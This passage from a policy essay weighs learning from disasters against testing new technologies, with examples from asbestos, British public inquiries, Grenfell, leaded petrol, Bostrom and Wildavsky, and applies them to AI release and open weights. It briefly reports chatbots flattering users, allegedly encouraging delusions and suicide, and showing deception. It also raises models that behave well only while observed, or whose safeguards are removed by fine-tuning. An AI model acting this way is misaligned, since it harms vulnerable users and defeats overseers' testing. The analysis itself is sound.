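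The histories in the two volumes have a selection problem. The Agency chose the 14 original cases from well-known hazards whose effects were already clear, and it acknowledged that most of the authors had taken part in the events and held strong views. Maynard agreed in a 2002 review, *Late lessons from early warnings*, that authorities should clearly have paid more attention to the warnings in some of the cases, but found the picture "a little less clear" in others. A collection of disasters can show that warnings came first, but not how many similar warnings were never followed by harm.

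A fairer method starts with the warnings. In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur (2004) used 30 to 50 years of hindsight to judge which of 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s were true. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary work at established institutions proved true more than twice as often as those from government officials or campaigners. Considering a warning's source could help regulators decide which to take up first, although it would have counted against Deane, a government official with no scientific post.

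The risk of false alarms is a better argument for starting with modest measures than for waiting. The European Environment Agency argues that authorities can lift a precaution once research shows the product is safe, although the public loses the product's benefits in the meantime. If Deane had been wrong, Britain would have lost the cost of some fans and a survey of factory workers.

### A health-risk score and a chatbot

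American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used product of this type. It ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care, a plausible stand-in for need because sick people's care usually costs more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The software therefore underestimated how much help Black patients needed.

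Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the medical records of nearly 50,000 patients at one large hospital. At the score that automatically put a patient forward for extra care, Black patients had about 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than White patients. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those above that score, but would have made up 46.5 per cent if equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify.

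Nothing about this harm could have started an inquiry. Patients whom the software passed over did not know they had been passed over, and their doctors saw only a score. The software predicted costs accurately for both groups, so a routine accuracy check would have found nothing wrong. The records dated from 2013 to 2015, so the problem lasted for years before anyone published it. The researchers found it only because they had both the scores and the records.

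Once the researchers had measured the bias, it was fairly quick to correct. The developer confirmed the result on data from about 3.7 million patients and worked with them on a version that predicted illness as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent. This gives some support to learning from use. But the developer could have made the same comparison with old records before selling the product. It needed only to ask whether equally sick people would get equal scores. That is the sort of question that belongs in an impact assessment, a written analysis of whom a system will affect.

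With chatbots, the dispute is about whether the product caused the harm at all. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

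People suffered from delusions and killed themselves long before chatbots existed, and people already in distress may turn to chatbots more often. A transcript is much better evidence than the story Murray heard from his patient, but it cannot show what would have happened without the conversation. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that was more than a million people. To find out whether ChatGPT made them worse or helped them, researchers would have to follow large groups of users and compare them with similar people who did not use it.

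The state suits came less than four years after ChatGPT's release, so this harm, if the allegations are true, has attracted attention far sooner than asbestos did. The delay between exposure and evident harm is also shorter, but it still exists. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide that April, which they blamed on ChatGPT and its GPT-4o model. The company denies responsibility. It had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model 19 days before the suit, and has released several newer models since. A study that followed users for two years would report on a model that most of them no longer used, and OpenAI could reply that the current one was safer. OpenAI holds most of the records that a quicker study would need, so outsiders depend on what the company shares or a court or regulator orders it to disclose.

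## Why the lessons of inquiries go unapplied

The Simpson Committee eventually held a full inquiry into asbestos, and the British government acted on its recommendations three years after receiving them. Many inquiries have had less effect. Britain is a useful place to study the problem because its governments appoint many inquiries, and researchers and parliamentary committees have tried to find out what resulted from them.

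A minister decides whether to hold a public inquiry, chooses the chair and sets the questions. Most British inquiries now run under the Inquiries Act 2005, which lets them compel people to testify and hand over evidence. An inquiry ceases to exist once it publishes its final report. The government does not have to carry out the recommendations or give reasons for rejecting them, and nobody systematically checks that it carries out the ones it accepts. Local Government Lawyer reported that a House of Lords committee saw the lack of any obligation to act as the main reason inquiries so often fail.

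The committee's former chair, Lord Norton, gave evidence in June 2026 to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Inquiry into the Recommendations of the Infected Blood Inquiry* (2026). He said that governments had accepted some recommendations that a later check showed they had never implemented.

### The British record

In 2017 the Institute for Government, a London think tank, counted 68 public inquiries since 1990. They had cost more than £639 million and made more than 2,600 recommendations, according to Shepheard's *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change*. One in seven had taken five years or more to report. Parliament's select committees, which scrutinise government departments, had carried out dedicated follow-ups of only six.

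The figure of six out of 68 measures only scrutiny, and a government can carry out recommendations without a committee watching. Nobody knows what share of the 2,600 recommendations the government carried out, because there is no good record of what happened to most of them. Shepheard points out that the known failures were discovered only because of a later inquiry or inquest. An ignored recommendation could therefore go unnoticed if nothing later prompted an investigation. After a fire killed 31 people at King's Cross underground station in 1987, the inquiry recommended better radio communication between transport and emergency workers. The inquest into the London bombings of July 2005 found that this had never happened. The inquiry into Harold Shipman, a doctor who murdered patients, proposed changes to how doctors certify deaths, and the later inquiry into poor care at Mid Staffordshire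 hospitals had to propose them again.

The Institute for Government's *Public inquiries*, an explainer updated in 2026, counts 3,175 recommendations from 54 inquiries between 1990 and 2024, and puts the cost of completed inquiries at £1.5 billion or more in 2024 prices. In January 2026 a record 27 inquiries were under way or announced. Completed inquiries took just over three years on average, though one took 45 days and another more than 13 years. But the UK government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025) says that statutory inquiries finishing in the previous five years had taken nearly five years each.

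The Lords committee repeated 25 recommendations that an earlier committee had made when it reviewed the Inquiries Act in 2014, plus one in altered form. Some had needed legislation, and Norton told the MPs that the government never found parliamentary time for it. In 2025 the government accepted some of the 25, said it had already carried out others, and would not commit to new legislation.

The committee also wanted a permanent parliamentary body to track what governments do with inquiry reports. The government left that to Parliament, and the committee was temporary and ceased to exist when it published its report. By June 2026 the job looked likely to fall to the committee of MPs that questioned Norton, whose chair described existing scrutiny as "more miss than hit". Meanwhile, Care Rights UK's *Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker* describes a website where bereaved families themselves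 follow the government's response to each of the Covid inquiry's recommendations.

### Lakanal House and Grenfell Tower

In July 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, a tower block in south London, killed six people. An inquest, rather than a public inquiry, investigated the deaths. Its powers were stronger in one respect, because anyone who received a coroner's letter recommending action had to reply within 56 days and say what they would do.

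The coroner, Frances Kirkham, wrote to Eric Pickles, the minister in charge of housing, on 28 March 2013. She recommended, among other things, that he review Approved Document B, the official guidance on meeting building fire safety rules, especially on how fire spreads over the outside of buildings. Pickles replied in May that research was under way and that a new edition would appear in 2016/17. He rejected another proposal, for boxes of building information for firefighters, as "unnecessary and disproportionate", according to Inside Housing's *Recommendation rejected by Pickles as ‘disproportionate’ in 2013 repeated in Grenfell Tower*.

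The reply met the legal duty, but the new edition did not appear. Peter Apps, news editor of the trade magazine *Inside Housing*, blamed the government's policy on regulation. Ministers had promised to remove twice as much regulation as they introduced, so officials who wanted to restrict cladding would have had to estimate the cost to business and find savings worth double. Officials also told campaigners that deaths from fire were falling and new rules were unnecessary. Deaths were falling, but the figures came mostly from small domestic fires and were weak evidence about the chance of a rare, very large one.

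When the ministers were later questioned, Stephen Williams, who was responsible for building regulations from October 2013 to May 2015, said he had never read Kirkham's letter, according to Inside Housing's *Minister responsible for implementing Lakanal fire recommendations never read them*. Pickles agreed that he had treated the recommendations "with some scepticism" because officials had told him the inquest heard confused evidence. Inside Housing's *Former minister admits scepticism over Lakanal recommendations* reports that he had not thought the change immediately urgent.

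In 2016 builders finished refurbishing Grenfell Tower in west London. They had covered it with aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. Approved Document B, the government's fire safety guidance, set a standard called Class 0 for the outer surfaces of tall buildings, and the panels had a certificate stating that they met it. On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of the tower and killed 72 people. The government later insisted that a stricter standard, in a different paragraph of the guidance, had applied to cladding all along.

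Apps argues that a review begun in 2013 might have removed the Class 0 wording, or at least the ambiguity, in time for the refurbishment. That is plausible, but reviewers might have missed the flaw. Clearer guidance also would not necessarily have stopped manufacturers from misleading their customers about fire tests, which the Grenfell inquiry later found they had done.

The inquiry published its final report in September 2024, more than seven years after the fire. By then, the government had banned combustible materials from the outer walls of new high-rise homes, in 2018, and Parliament had passed a building safety law, in 2022. But the UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) lists only 30 of 61 outstanding recommendations as complete, including nine of the 28 on the construction industry. Ministers do not expect to publish the results of a full review of Approved Document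 B until 2027, 14 years after Kirkham asked for one.

Recommendations counted as complete may also have changed less than that label suggests. Two of them asked the government to have a panel *consider* changes to building control, so the panel's work completed them whether or not anything changed. Another called for a legal duty to keep a public record of what governments do about inquiry recommendations. The UK government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026) counts this one as complete, although it shows that ministers accepted it only "in principle".

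### Fantasy documents

The sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for emergency plans that reassure people about disasters nobody could really control. BP's plan for a spill in the Gulf of Mexico became a famous example in 2010, when the *Deepwater Horizon* rig exploded and reporters read the plan. It listed walruses among the local wildlife, though none live there, and named a scientist who had died in 2005 as an expert.

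Thomas Birkland extended the term "fantasy documents" to the reports governments write after disasters. *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009) argues that many "lessons learned" reports exist mainly to show that somebody in authority has done something. Officials are under pressure to publish quickly, before anyone has established what went wrong. Once published, the report has served its purpose, so people ignore it.

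Such reports persist partly because it is hard to test whether anyone has learned. Suppose a city rewrites its evacuation plan after a flood. The new plan alone doesn't show that officials learned anything. A researcher would also need evidence that the change addressed what had gone wrong and that staff now act differently. The researcher would then have to wait for a comparable flood to see whether fewer people die, and by then the city will have changed in other ways. Drills can test some of this sooner, but only for the kinds of flood that someone has thought of.

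The theory has a similar weakness, since writers rarely admit that their reports are empty. A report may also be sound even if nobody acts on it. Kirkham's letter was specific and addressed a real danger, so it was not a fantasy document, though the reply promising a new edition was closer to being one.

### Hindsight and the last accident

Investigators already know the outcome, which affects how they judge the people involved. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar historical events and told some of them how the events ended. Those who knew the ending rated it as more likely than the others did, and largely failed to notice that knowing it had influenced them. Kirkham's letter now looks like the warning that mattered most, but in 2013 it was one of many demands on a government department, and a fair judgement of Pickles would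 compare it with the others. An inquiry that doesn't make this comparison will tend to blame individuals for missing a warning that seems obvious in hindsight, when it would be more useful to find that the department had no reliable way to sort the warnings it received.

Knowing how a disaster happened also draws attention to that exact sequence of events. After hijackers took over four airliners on 11 September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that people in the cabin could not force open. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight used such a door to lock out the captain, then flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard. The rule was not necessarily a mistake, because the doors may well have prevented hijackings, but they also made it easier for a pilot to crash a plane deliberately.

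### Oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises

Britain's record could reflect British habits. *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) compared ten cases in offshore oil, nuclear power and finance from several industrialised democracies, and found that the results varied. Some governments made cosmetic changes that hid inaction, while others tightened standards, reorganised agencies, required more disclosure or gave companies stronger reasons to be careful.

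Some reforms in these industries seem to have worked. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress passed a law requiring oil tankers without double hulls to leave American waters by 2015. By the tanker owners' own count, spills of more than 700 tonnes fell worldwide from nearly eight a year in the 1990s to fewer than two a year in the 2010s. Such spills had already fallen by about two-thirds between the 1970s and the 1990s, so double hulls account for only part of the decline.

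The accident at Three Mile Island led to few new laws, but within nine months the American nuclear industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each reactor. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. Companies had a strong reason to cooperate, because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them.

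The response to *Deepwater Horizon* was more mixed. After the explosion killed 11 workers, the government broke up the agency that had both collected revenue from oil companies and regulated their safety. The presidential commission on the spill ended after it reported in January 2011, much as a British inquiry would. Its seven members continued privately and began publishing grades for the response, including a D for Congress in 2012.

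Governments can also apply a lesson and later undo it. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, Congress imposed stricter supervision on American banks with more than $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the main threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, collapsed in March 2023. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that the looser rules had weakened supervision.

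Balleisen and colleagues recommend permanent expert bodies to investigate crises, like those that investigate air accidents. A permanent body keeps its staff and what they have learned between disasters, and can check what happened to its earlier recommendations.

### Accident lessons that AI developers have not taken up

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply the study of past disasters to AI. They argue that before a disaster, people inside an organisation usually knew of the hazard, but the way the organisation worked kept them from acting on it. They describe six lessons that organisations keep failing to learn.

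The lessons of inquiries go unapplied because organisations underestimate risk, hurry, and reward growth over caution. At Chernobyl, the operators delayed a safety test until late at night so the reactor could keep powering factories with end-of-quarter targets to meet, and the late shift did not recognise the danger. Kroll and colleagues see the same pressures in talk of an "AI race" and in companies whose safety reviewers cannot veto a release.

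Organisations also discourage bad news. Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff found in a test that rising interest rates could badly damage its bond holdings, and the bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, losses on bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank.

Another lesson is that safe components do not guarantee a safe system. According to Kroll and colleagues, the Chernobyl investigation found parts that interacted in ways the designers had not intended, rather than a single failed part. An AI company can make a similar mistake if it tests a model on its own and treats a good score as proof that a hospital can safely use it. The remaining lesson is that the person supervising a system can be blamed when it fails. In 2018 an Uber test car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her, and prosecutors charged the safety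 driver. A hospital that tells nurses to check a chatbot's advice on medicines may be exposing them to blame in the same way.

The argument relies on examples of failure, but many hurried, growth-minded companies never have a disaster. Without comparing the two groups, it is impossible to say how much each habit adds to the risk. Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about future AI systems that might themselves cause a catastrophe, as a distraction from harms already occurring. Their lessons may apply to such systems too, but their evidence doesn't come from them.

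They are just as sceptical of common remedies. Documents and audits can become "expensive but meaningless rituals", a phrase they take from the accounting scholar Michael Power, and a safety test achieves little if managers release a product that fails it. They prefer a practice that large technology companies use to keep their services running. Engineers and managers agree beforehand how much a service may fail, and they delay new features once it exceeds that limit. Managers can overrule this, but they give something up when they do. The practice protects reliability, which the company wants anyway, so it might work less well against harms to other people.

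### Would better follow-up be enough?

Several inquiries suggest that lessons go unapplied mainly for lack of follow-up. The Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. The inquiry led regulators and companies to change how they ran offshore platforms, and Shepheard notes that no such accident has happened there since. Before they start work, operators now have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an installation is safe enough. An investigation after a disaster therefore led to a form of analysis in advance. Inquiries into two rail crashes led Britain to set up a permanent rail accident investigator. After the Mid Staffordshire report, the health department published a first plan within a month and a detailed one nine months later, and a select committee examined the department's response.

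These are probably among the easier cases, with an established regulator or a single department in charge. Lakanal House had some of the same advantages, including a named minister and a deadline for replying, but the process still failed because nobody was responsible for following up on the new edition. A public tracker would have made the missed promise harder to overlook, though it would not have settled whether the change was worth the cost. Ministers are entitled to reject a bad recommendation if they explain why.

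Organisations also ignore warnings before a disaster. Engineers cautioned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather in 1986, and NASA went ahead. Silicon Valley Bank had its own test results more than two years before it collapsed. Somebody with authority must also act on a safety assessment of an AI model, so the failure to act on findings is a reason to prefer testing before release only if a bad result can hold the release back.

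Better follow-up cannot fix delay or a narrow focus on the last accident. If Britain had opened a statutory inquiry into ChatGPT on its release in November 2022, at the recent average pace it would not report until the second half of 2027. AI has no permanent investigative body to shorten that wait. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents in 2026, but unlike a statutory inquiry, it cannot compel a company to produce evidence. An inquiry's technical findings would be out of date by the time it reported, but recommendations about how organisations behave stay useful for longer. London still needed the radios 17 years after the King's Cross inquiry recommended them. Similarly, a duty to report breaches quickly, such as the one Australia is planning, would apply to whatever model a company was running at the time.

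## Harms that cannot be corrected afterwards

Governments could fix much of what is wrong with inquiries by setting shorter deadlines and making ministers answer for the recommendations, but that would not help if the findings arrived too late to use. David Collingridge argued that this happens when a technology has become too expensive to change, and Nick Bostrom argued that it happens when a disaster leaves nobody able to change anything. People often treat the two arguments as one, but they have different premises and lead to different remedies.

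### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people must foresee them and be able to change the technology in time. In its early years, they can change it easily but know too little about its effects. By the time they know the effects, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, restates this as a formal dilemma. A society that tries to predict the effects fails because its predictions are unreliable, and one that waits and reacts fails because the technology has become rigid.

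Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution they would cause. Cars later became hard to change because other things had come to depend on them and would have to change too. USC Dornsife's *Erik van Der Vleuten talks about the unintended consequences of technology* lists some of these things: technical standards, factories, supply lines and trained workers.

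Leaded petrol shows how this happens. In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that a small amount of a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and filling stations began selling the treated fuel in 1923. Carmakers could then build more powerful engines that compressed the fuel harder, but those engines needed high-octane petrol, and adding lead was the cheapest way to make it. Refiners relied on lead instead of investing in equipment to make high-octane petrol without it. Lead also protected the engine's valve seats, so manufacturers could make them from softer metal. Each decision made sense for the firm that took it but made lead more expensive to remove.

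American regulators who set out to remove lead from petrol in the 1970s had to work in stages. Filling stations installed separate pumps for unleaded petrol, and most new cars came with catalytic converters that lead would have ruined, while owners of older cars kept buying leaded petrol. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles only in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

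Leaded petrol supports Collingridge's claim that established technologies are expensive to change better than it supports his claim that their harms cannot be foreseen. Lead was a known poison in 1923, workers making the additive died of it in 1924, and several public health scientists objected publicly in 1925. They could not yet show what traces of lead in exhaust would do to children, but they knew enough to justify investigating. Croy similarly argues that prediction is usually neither perfect nor impossible. The designer of an electric car in 1990 could foresee far more of its consequences than a carmaker could in 1908.

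The record of regulation since 1980 also suggests that the dilemma is less severe than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways, such as emitting a known pollutant, so regulators can predict the harm. Regulators have still tended to act late. Countries did clean up their cars, but only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. The article counts this as a success only if the environment does not suddenly collapse or suffer permanent damage in the meantime.

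The article is less optimistic about artificial intelligence, which it groups with nanotechnology and synthetic biology as technologies that are hard to define. "AI" covers many activities, and the risks depend heavily on how people use it, so a rule aimed at "AI" can easily apply to the wrong activities. Nuclear power has been easier to control, even though its risks are hard to calculate, because a small number of competent organisations run all the reactors. Frontier AI is similarly concentrated as long as a few companies run the models on their own servers.

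Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much of it is worth buying without the predictions Collingridge thought impossible. In 1908, for example, nobody could have put a price on monitoring for a kind of pollution that nobody expected. The objection is weaker when a developer has two ways to do nearly the same thing and could later undo only one of them.

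### Bostrom's argument about trial and error

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) classifies risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A car theft affects one person, who can recover. An existential risk is one whose bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce what it could become. By this standard, even the world wars and the Black Death were recoverable, though they were terrible for the people affected.

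Humanity learned to manage most dangers by suffering them repeatedly. For existential risks, Bostrom writes, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". He describes the usual reactive approach as "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience", and calls it unworkable here. He restated the argument in 2013, and Tegmark's contrast between fire and nuclear weapons relies on the same idea. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

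1. People can reduce a risk by trial and error only if an error leaves someone able to act differently next time.
2. An existential disaster leaves nobody in that position.
3. So nobody can learn to prevent existential disasters by going through one.
4. Smaller accidents will not teach people enough beforehand.
5. Some technologies carry an existential risk that is too large to ignore.
6. So people must reduce the risk from those technologies before the first disaster, through foresight and prevention, and accept the cost.

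The first three steps are hard to dispute because they follow almost entirely from the definition of an existential disaster. The argument is much easier to challenge on whether smaller accidents would give enough warning. Bostrom accepts in a footnote that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the risk of a very large one, but says that most serious existential risks have no precedent.

People can be just as unsure whether a technology carries such a risk at all. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom counts this as an existential risk because people have to act on what they know at the time, even though ignition later proved to be physically impossible. The physicists could not safely test the possibility by experiment, so they relied on calculations, which turned out to be right. But calculations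 can also be badly wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to release the energy of about six million tonnes of TNT, but it released the energy of about 15 million. Analysis in advance may be the only way to assess a risk of this kind, even if it is unreliable.

Bostrom's conclusion does not mean that every new product needs testing before release. For example, it does not apply to a biased hospital score, which a developer can correct. Bostrom also warns that stronger versions of the precautionary principle, such as those that assign the burden of proof, can easily become "unreasonably simplistic".

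Bostrom calls for foresight, but Collingridge thought that useful foresight about a young technology was impossible. If both were right, people would have to prevent the worst disasters without knowing what they would be. Their best option would be to avoid steps they could not reverse.

### What cannot be taken back in AI

Countries eventually withdrew leaded petrol, although doing so was expensive. The damage it had done to children's brains was permanent, but society never lost its ability to respond. Calling a harm "irreversible" is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies whether the product cannot be withdrawn, the injury cannot be healed, or society can no longer respond.

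Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to release advanced models, warns that users can also get round a released model's built-in safeguards, for example by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute, a few minutes of fine-tuning on a few dozen examples is enough to defeat current methods of making a model resist such tampering. A developer that finds a flaw in its safeguards can publish a corrected version, but anyone who wants the flawed one can keep using it.

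A release that cannot be undone is not necessarily harmful. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse, and then published it. Copies are still available, but the model is so weak by present standards that nobody has any reason to recall them. Permanence makes a missed hazard more serious, for example when a model that can help someone make a biological weapon wrongly passes a test.

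A company can correct a widely copied model if it runs all the copies itself. A bad update can reach hundreds of millions of people at once, but the company can distribute a repair just as quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and began withdrawing it within days. A carmaker could not replace every engine on the road that fast. Copying makes correction harder when the copies are outside the developer's control, whether because the developer published the weights, a thief stole them or a model copied itself elsewhere.

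Dependence on AI is closer to Collingridge's problem, although it can develop in months rather than decades. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the attachment delayed the change but did not prevent it. A firm that has reorganised its work around one model has to spend more to change, and more still if its staff forget how to do the work themselves. The firm can still correct this, at an expense, by hiring and training people again.

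Bostrom's argument applies only if AI could take away society's ability to respond. His 2002 list of ways humanity might end includes a superintelligent machine with badly chosen goals and the power to pursue them. Someone might also use an AI system to help release an engineered disease that kills enormous numbers of people. Neither has happened, and experts disagree widely about how likely they are.

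### Wildavsky's defence of trial and error

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that demands for proof of safety would make people less safe. Wildavsky (1979) defends this view in *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated four days after the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island began. He argues that if people may try something only when they already know how it will turn out, "you can't do anything new at all", and the steam engine would never have passed such a test.

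Many new technologies would make people safer, so banning risky trials leaves older dangers in place. Early models of a machine are also usually unreliable, and later ones improve because people use the early ones and find their faults. Fewer trials mean fewer faults found. If a patient dies because a hospital waited too long for a better diagnostic tool, that death is as irreversible as one caused by a faulty tool's misdiagnosis, but an inquiry is unlikely to examine the death caused by waiting.

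Wildavsky adds that guarding against everything can itself concentrate risk. The dangers people can imagine are endless, so protection against all of them is very expensive, and small organisations cannot afford it. The large ones that remain tend to respond in the same way, so when one is wrong, the others are likely to be wrong too. Extra safeguards can also interfere with each other. *Nuclear Power Regulation*, by Wildavsky and Nichols, gave this warning about the safety systems that regulators had required in nuclear plants.

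Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) turned this into a general preference for learning from harm and recovering from it (resilience) over predicting and preventing it (anticipation). Resilience takes wealth, knowledge and capable organisations that can deal with dangers nobody predicted. According to Wildavsky and Wildavsky's *Risk and Safety*, anticipation requires people to know what the harm will be, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. They often know none of these about a new technology.

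In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of the book, Short (1990) accepts that much vital knowledge comes only from use. But Short objects that the people who suffer from the errors, such as the asbestos workers, are often not the people who gain from the lessons, and that companies' short-term interests do not reliably lead them to look for their own mistakes. Short also warns that industrial damage to the natural world may be approaching a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible and more experience would not help.

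Wildavsky partly accepted this last point. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) say that people in a world where the slightest error could spread into a catastrophe would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". The 1979 letter proposes guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealing with the rest as they come. The 1988 book, as Short quotes it, advises people to sample the unknown "in small doses". Wildavsky's case for trial and error therefore assumes that the doses can be kept small. Steam boilers met this condition, since an exploding boiler killed only people nearby and engineers could study what was left.

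### AI as normal technology

The most developed version of this view for AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread gradually through society, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and people to stay in control of it. They call the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI acting against its makers' intentions "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. Astronomers faced similar uncertainty in early 2025, when they gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further observations settled whether it would.

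Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust numerical estimates of AI risk. There are no past AI catastrophes to base them on, as insurers use past car accidents to estimate the risk of new ones, and forecasters' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. They conclude that governments should prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Many resilience measures meet this standard. Stronger protection for computer networks, checks on orders for dangerous biological materials, incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers would be useful whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligent machine.

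They reject what they call nonproliferation, which includes licences to build or distribute powerful AI and bans on open weights, because the techniques for building capable models are already widely known and criminals can ignore a licensing rule. Restrictions would also leave fewer companies in the market, so more products would share the same weaknesses. Computer worms once spread easily for a similar reason, because so many people used Microsoft Windows. A society that relied on keeping dangerous models scarce would be poorly prepared when somebody leaked one. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* similarly favours permitting open models by default and restricting them only on sufficiently strong evidence of an unacceptable risk.

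These are good reasons not to rely on restrictions alone, but weaker reasons not to test first. In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan treat voluntary evaluations before release as a fairly mild measure that could, if done well, give defenders time to prepare. They believe that restrictions can delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months at most, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. A few months may be enough for a hospital to repair its software if someone tells it what to repair, so in this case testing before release is part of resilience.

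Narayanan and Kapoor's advice on open weights is harder to defend. They acknowledge that open releases, which promote competition and help defenders, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing such policies cautiously for now, while improving governments' readiness to change course. But a government that changed course could stop only future releases. Models already published would stay in circulation, so readiness to change course does less to make open releases safe than it does for any other policy on their list.

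The asteroid comparison has a related weakness, because astronomers could watch the asteroid from a safe distance, years before it might have arrived. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on Bostrom's later idea that some invention might destroy civilisation by default, argues that statistics cannot settle whether such an invention exists until somebody makes it or there is nothing left to invent. The essay also opposes the global government Bostrom proposed as a remedy, on the grounds that it would probably raise the risk of extinction. But if the essay is right about the statistics, a long run of AI releases without a catastrophe cannot show that the next one is safe. Research into how the models work might still provide some evidence.

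### The premise that decides the dispute

Wildavsky and Bostrom agreed that people need to anticipate a disaster from which they could not recover, and Bostrom did not object to learning from ordinary accidents. When the dispute turns to AI, they disagree about whether serious failures will start small enough to survive and clear enough to learn from. Economists have formally modeled how the prospect of learning changes an irreversible decision, but their models cannot establish whether AI failures will start that way.

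Narayanan and Kapoor think small failures will come before serious ones. They argue that a system that took commands too literally would misbehave in minor tasks, and that its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. The breach of the Australian Medicare portal partly supports their view, since it did little damage and led OpenAI to add monitoring. However, the company found the breach only in a later review. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* notes that some of the most disturbing incidents have involved closed models, which developers are best placed to monitor.

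Early warnings would also fail if a system behaved well in minor tasks because it was being observed, then badly once it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem and expect AI to help people detect it. They may be right, but the safety of trial and error would then depend on how well detection works, and developers need to know that before they give a system more power.

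The speed of adoption also matters, because people need time to act on a small failure before a larger one follows. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor saw no examples yet of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks. But later that year OpenAI estimated that large numbers of people were talking to ChatGPT about suicide. They had started doing so without anyone approving the chatbot for that use, so caution by hospitals and other institutions did not slow them down.

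All AI incidents so far have been recoverable, but this does not settle whether AI is a normal technology, because one would expect the same in the years before an unrecoverable failure. For most uses of AI this doubt hardly matters, because a mistake in a translation tool or a spam filter plainly does little harm. It matters most for frontier models with dangerous abilities, particularly for the decision to publish their weights.

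A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights can often avoid choosing between the two sides. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a policy from an American AI company that regards safe open models as a public good, combines safety testing with staged releases and support for defenders, because release is irreversible. *Beyond the Binary* proposes several levels of openness, depending on a rigorous risk assessment. A company can sell access to a model for six months before publishing the weights, and learn from real use while it can still switch the model off. This is about as close as AI comes to Collingridge's correctable decision, and it provides the experience that Wildavsky thought no analysis could replace. The delay achieves much less if a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model in the meantime.

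## Liability after harm or approval before release: the economic comparison

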